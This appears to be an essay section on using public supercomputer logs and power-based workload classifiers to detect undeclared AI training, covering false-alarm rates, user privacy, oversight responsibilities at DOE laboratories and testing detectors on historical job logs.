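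Public supercomputers run some AI, and they will probably run more. A 2024 amendment allowed EuroHPC, which pools European countries' supercomputers, to set up "AI Factories" that devote some of that capacity to AI training, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the United States, a new machine, Lux, uses AMD's AI chips. It is the first of two machines that AMD is developing in a $1 billion deal with the Department of Energy, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026).

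This work is mostly open and approved, so nobody needs a classifier to learn that it exists. The logs could help detect unapproved AI work.

### Ten jobs in a million

Classifiers have become good at recognising AI training in tests, as Gargiulo and Kulp showed with a single GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, worked with a whole data centre's power supply. Training repeats the same steps, and their method tracks this rhythm as its speed changes. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

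The method needs only two readings a second, about twice as many as facilities often take and far fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp needed. But it only had to distinguish training from running a finished model, while a supercomputer's staff would have to distinguish training from thousands of scientific programs, many of which also repeat the same steps for hours.

Even a better classifier would produce a lot of false alarms, because the jobs it is looking for would be so rare. Suppose a facility runs a million jobs in a year and ten of them are of concern. A classifier detects 99 percent of those ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

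- 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 real cases
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one flag in 1,000 is real. If each flag takes 15 minutes to check, staff will need about 2,500 hours to check them all, more than a full-time employee works in a year. After a few hundred false alarms, they may well stop checking carefully. Heim and colleagues worry about false alarms even at cloud companies, where they think a 5 percent error rate may be too high because of the possible consequences for a wrongly reported customer.

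Staff can easily narrow the search by job size. Suppose that only 5,000 of the million jobs are large enough to matter, and that they include all ten of concern. The classifier then raises about 50 false alarms and finds the same ten cases, so one flag in six is real. Staff should add up computing by project rather than by job, because time limits normally force a long training run to save its progress and continue in another job.

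The example is still too optimistic, because it assumes that the classifier can distinguish a job of concern from approved AI research. Existing classifiers recognise training whether or not it was approved. If 200 of the 5,000 large jobs were approved training runs, the classifier would correctly identify about 198 of them as training, and staff would have about 256 flags to check. Staff could not tell from power or memory measurements which training runs had permission.

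### What a public facility knows about its users

Staff at a public facility can look up who had permission, because they know much more about their users than a cloud company does:

| | Public facility | Commercial cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who is using it? | A named person on a named project; at Oak Ridge, users must reapply every year | A customer account, with details that the customer may be able to falsify |
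| What is it for? | A proposal that others have reviewed | Often unknown, though Heim and colleagues would ask large customers |
| How much may they use? | A fixed allocation | Whatever they pay for and the provider can supply |
| What may the operator inspect? | At Oak Ridge, any file or activity | Usually not the customer's code or data |

A reviewed proposal is close to the declaration that Heim and colleagues want cloud customers to make, and the facility already has it on file. In the example, staff could use the proposals to set aside the 198 approved training runs, leaving 58 flags, ten of them real. They could then compare the remaining jobs with the software each project said it would use. A climate group that runs its usual climate model needs no further attention. If this explained 40 of the 48 remaining false alarms, staff would have 18 jobs to examine closely, more than half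 of them real.

The numbers are invented, but the order of the steps matters. Checking job size and project records removes far more false alarms than a slightly better classifier could, and staff can do both checks without new equipment.

Exempting approved projects is risky because a group with permission to train a small weather model could train something else, and its readings would show AI training, as expected. Staff could compare the amount of computing used with the amount proposed, but this would not catch a project that stayed within its allocation.

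Proposals are also limited as evidence. Scientists write them months in advance, and good research often changes direction. INCITE's reviews cover the science and the software, not whether a resulting model would be safe.

A determined user could also disguise a workload, although in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations even the most effective disguise usually failed over a full day. The test's false-alarm rate was 0.1 percent per run, which would still mean about 1,000 false alarms across the million jobs in the example.

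### Who may look at the logs?

Anyone who wants an account at Oak Ridge must accept that they have no expectation of privacy on its systems. Under OLCF's policy, the company that runs the laboratory may monitor all activity, open any file or email, and pass what it learns to authorised people or investigators without telling the user. The company keeps this right while the user has access and for three years afterwards.

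On paper, OLCF's policy covers any use of the logs for oversight, but a scientist whose simulation fits only on Frontier has no real choice about accepting it. When OLCF wrote the policy, users would have expected staff to look for break-ins and misuse. Routinely searching everyone's research for signs of dangerous AI would go considerably further, and a facility that wants to do it should tell its users first. European centres would also have to consider the EU's data-protection law, which limits how operators may handle personal data, including logs of what a named person did.

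Supervising agents raises a more everyday version of the same problem, because a detailed record of an agent's commands will usually include its user's commands too.

Logs can also reveal unpublished research. Someone who saw a list of jobs with names like `alloy12_900K_v2` would learn which alloys a scientist was studying and at what temperatures. Companies that use these machines have commercial reasons to keep such details private. Combining several laboratories' logs would make the problem worse by creating a more attractive target. Sastry and colleagues give a similar warning about regulators that collect information on AI companies' training runs.

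Much of this risk is avoidable. Heim and colleagues suggest making high-level usage data available to regulators on request, while keeping detailed records confidential unless an investigation needs them. A supercomputer centre could keep its logs where they are and report only that a project had trained a model above a certain size, which would leave out the scientist's 65 alloy jobs.

Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from oversight. Most scientists' work on a public supercomputer would then be out of scope. They also recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year and adding legal safeguards, such as protection for whistleblowers and a chance to challenge decisions in court. A facility could start with a simpler safeguard by recording each time staff open a user's logs and why.

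These protections conflict somewhat with effective detection. Small biological models are among the more worrying cases, and they fall below any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary scientists. Lowering the threshold to include these models would bring thousands of harmless projects under scrutiny. Facilities would probably do better to ask about such models when a project applies for computing time, since that requires no monitoring.

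### Who could act on them?

DOE, its contractors and NIST each have a role in overseeing the US laboratories' supercomputers. DOE owns and funds the laboratories. Contractors such as UT-Battelle at Oak Ridge run them and employ the staff who would see an unusual job first. NIST writes technical guidance.

The contractors' staff have the most direct power. They can cancel a job or disable an account, and a project can lose its allocation. They also don't need a new AI law to stop an undeclared training run. For example, using computing time allocated to an alloy project to train a chatbot would break Oak Ridge's rule on project scope, even if the chatbot were safe.

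An approved run is harder to stop because it breaks no rule. If staff suspected that an approved model was dangerous, they would have to persuade someone to stop work the facility had agreed to support. DOE is the obvious authority because it can set conditions for all its laboratories, but it also leads the Genesis Mission, so its officials would be judging projects they want to succeed. A review by people outside the mission would be more convincing.

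NIST could help to define what facilities should record, but it doesn't police them. Its Special Publication 800-223, a 2024 guide to supercomputer security, divides a machine into four zones: user access, management, computing and data storage. It describes the threats to each zone and how to protect it. A standard for overseeing AI could build on this, for example by specifying which records to keep for each zone and for how long. NIST (2026) announced that it has also joined the Genesis Mission through its AI centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

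None of the facilities' published policies appears to make anyone responsible for looking for advanced AI in the logs. This gap is more basic than the accuracy of classifiers, because a flag is useful only if someone is required to read it, knows whom to call and can defend the decision to stop a scientist's work.

How much time staff would have to catch a training run depends on its size. A project that used 2 million node-hours on Frontier, running on 1,000 nodes at a time, would take 83 days, so even a weekly report would catch it in time. Small models would leave much less time. At 30 percent of theoretical speed, 1,000 Frontier nodes would perform 10²³ operations in about 60 hours, so a run that began on a Friday evening could finish early on Monday. To catch it, staff would need an automatic alert and someone on call over the weekend.

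### Sharing a facility with an AI company

The roles become less clear when an AI company's models run on a laboratory's machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.)

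Such partnerships partly strengthen the case for using facility logs, because they bring some advanced AI onto machines that a public body controls. The laboratory can see how much computing the model uses without relying on the company's reports. But a laboratory that depends on the company's models has reasons to avoid asking awkward questions. The company also has reasons to restrict what the laboratory may record, since a model's parameters would be valuable to competitors. Any agreement should therefore settle in advance which logs the laboratory keeps and who outside the partnership may read them.

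CSIS is mainly concerned with theft. Classified weapons systems stay on closed networks, but AI training and data sharing often happen in less restricted environments, where the partners' security practices are uneven. An intruder trying to steal an AI company's work might also learn about nuclear research, and detailed oversight logs would be one more thing to steal. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for access to the department's planned science cloud, and the same checks should apply to people who read the logs.

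### Testing detectors on old logs

Public facilities could also help test workload classifiers, even though most advanced AI runs elsewhere. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested classifiers on workloads they ran themselves, usually on a few kinds of hardware. Real users' jobs are much more varied, so nobody knows how many false alarms a cloud company would get. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested classifiers on workloads designed to mislead them.

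A supercomputer centre has logs of real jobs and proposals that explain what most of them were for. It could run a classifier on a year of old logs without showing it the proposals, then check each flagged job against them. This would give a realistic false-alarm rate for a machine full of climate models and molecular simulations, without interrupting anyone's research. Staff would also have to check some of the unflagged jobs, since a proposal may be out of date. Before sharing data with outside researchers, they would need to remove names and get permission.

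Testing the classifier on the laboratories' logs would show governments how well it works before they require cloud companies to install it. A good result would be better evidence than any simulation or single-GPU test can provide. For detecting advanced AI, the test would probably be more valuable than anything the logs are likely to reveal about the laboratories' own users.
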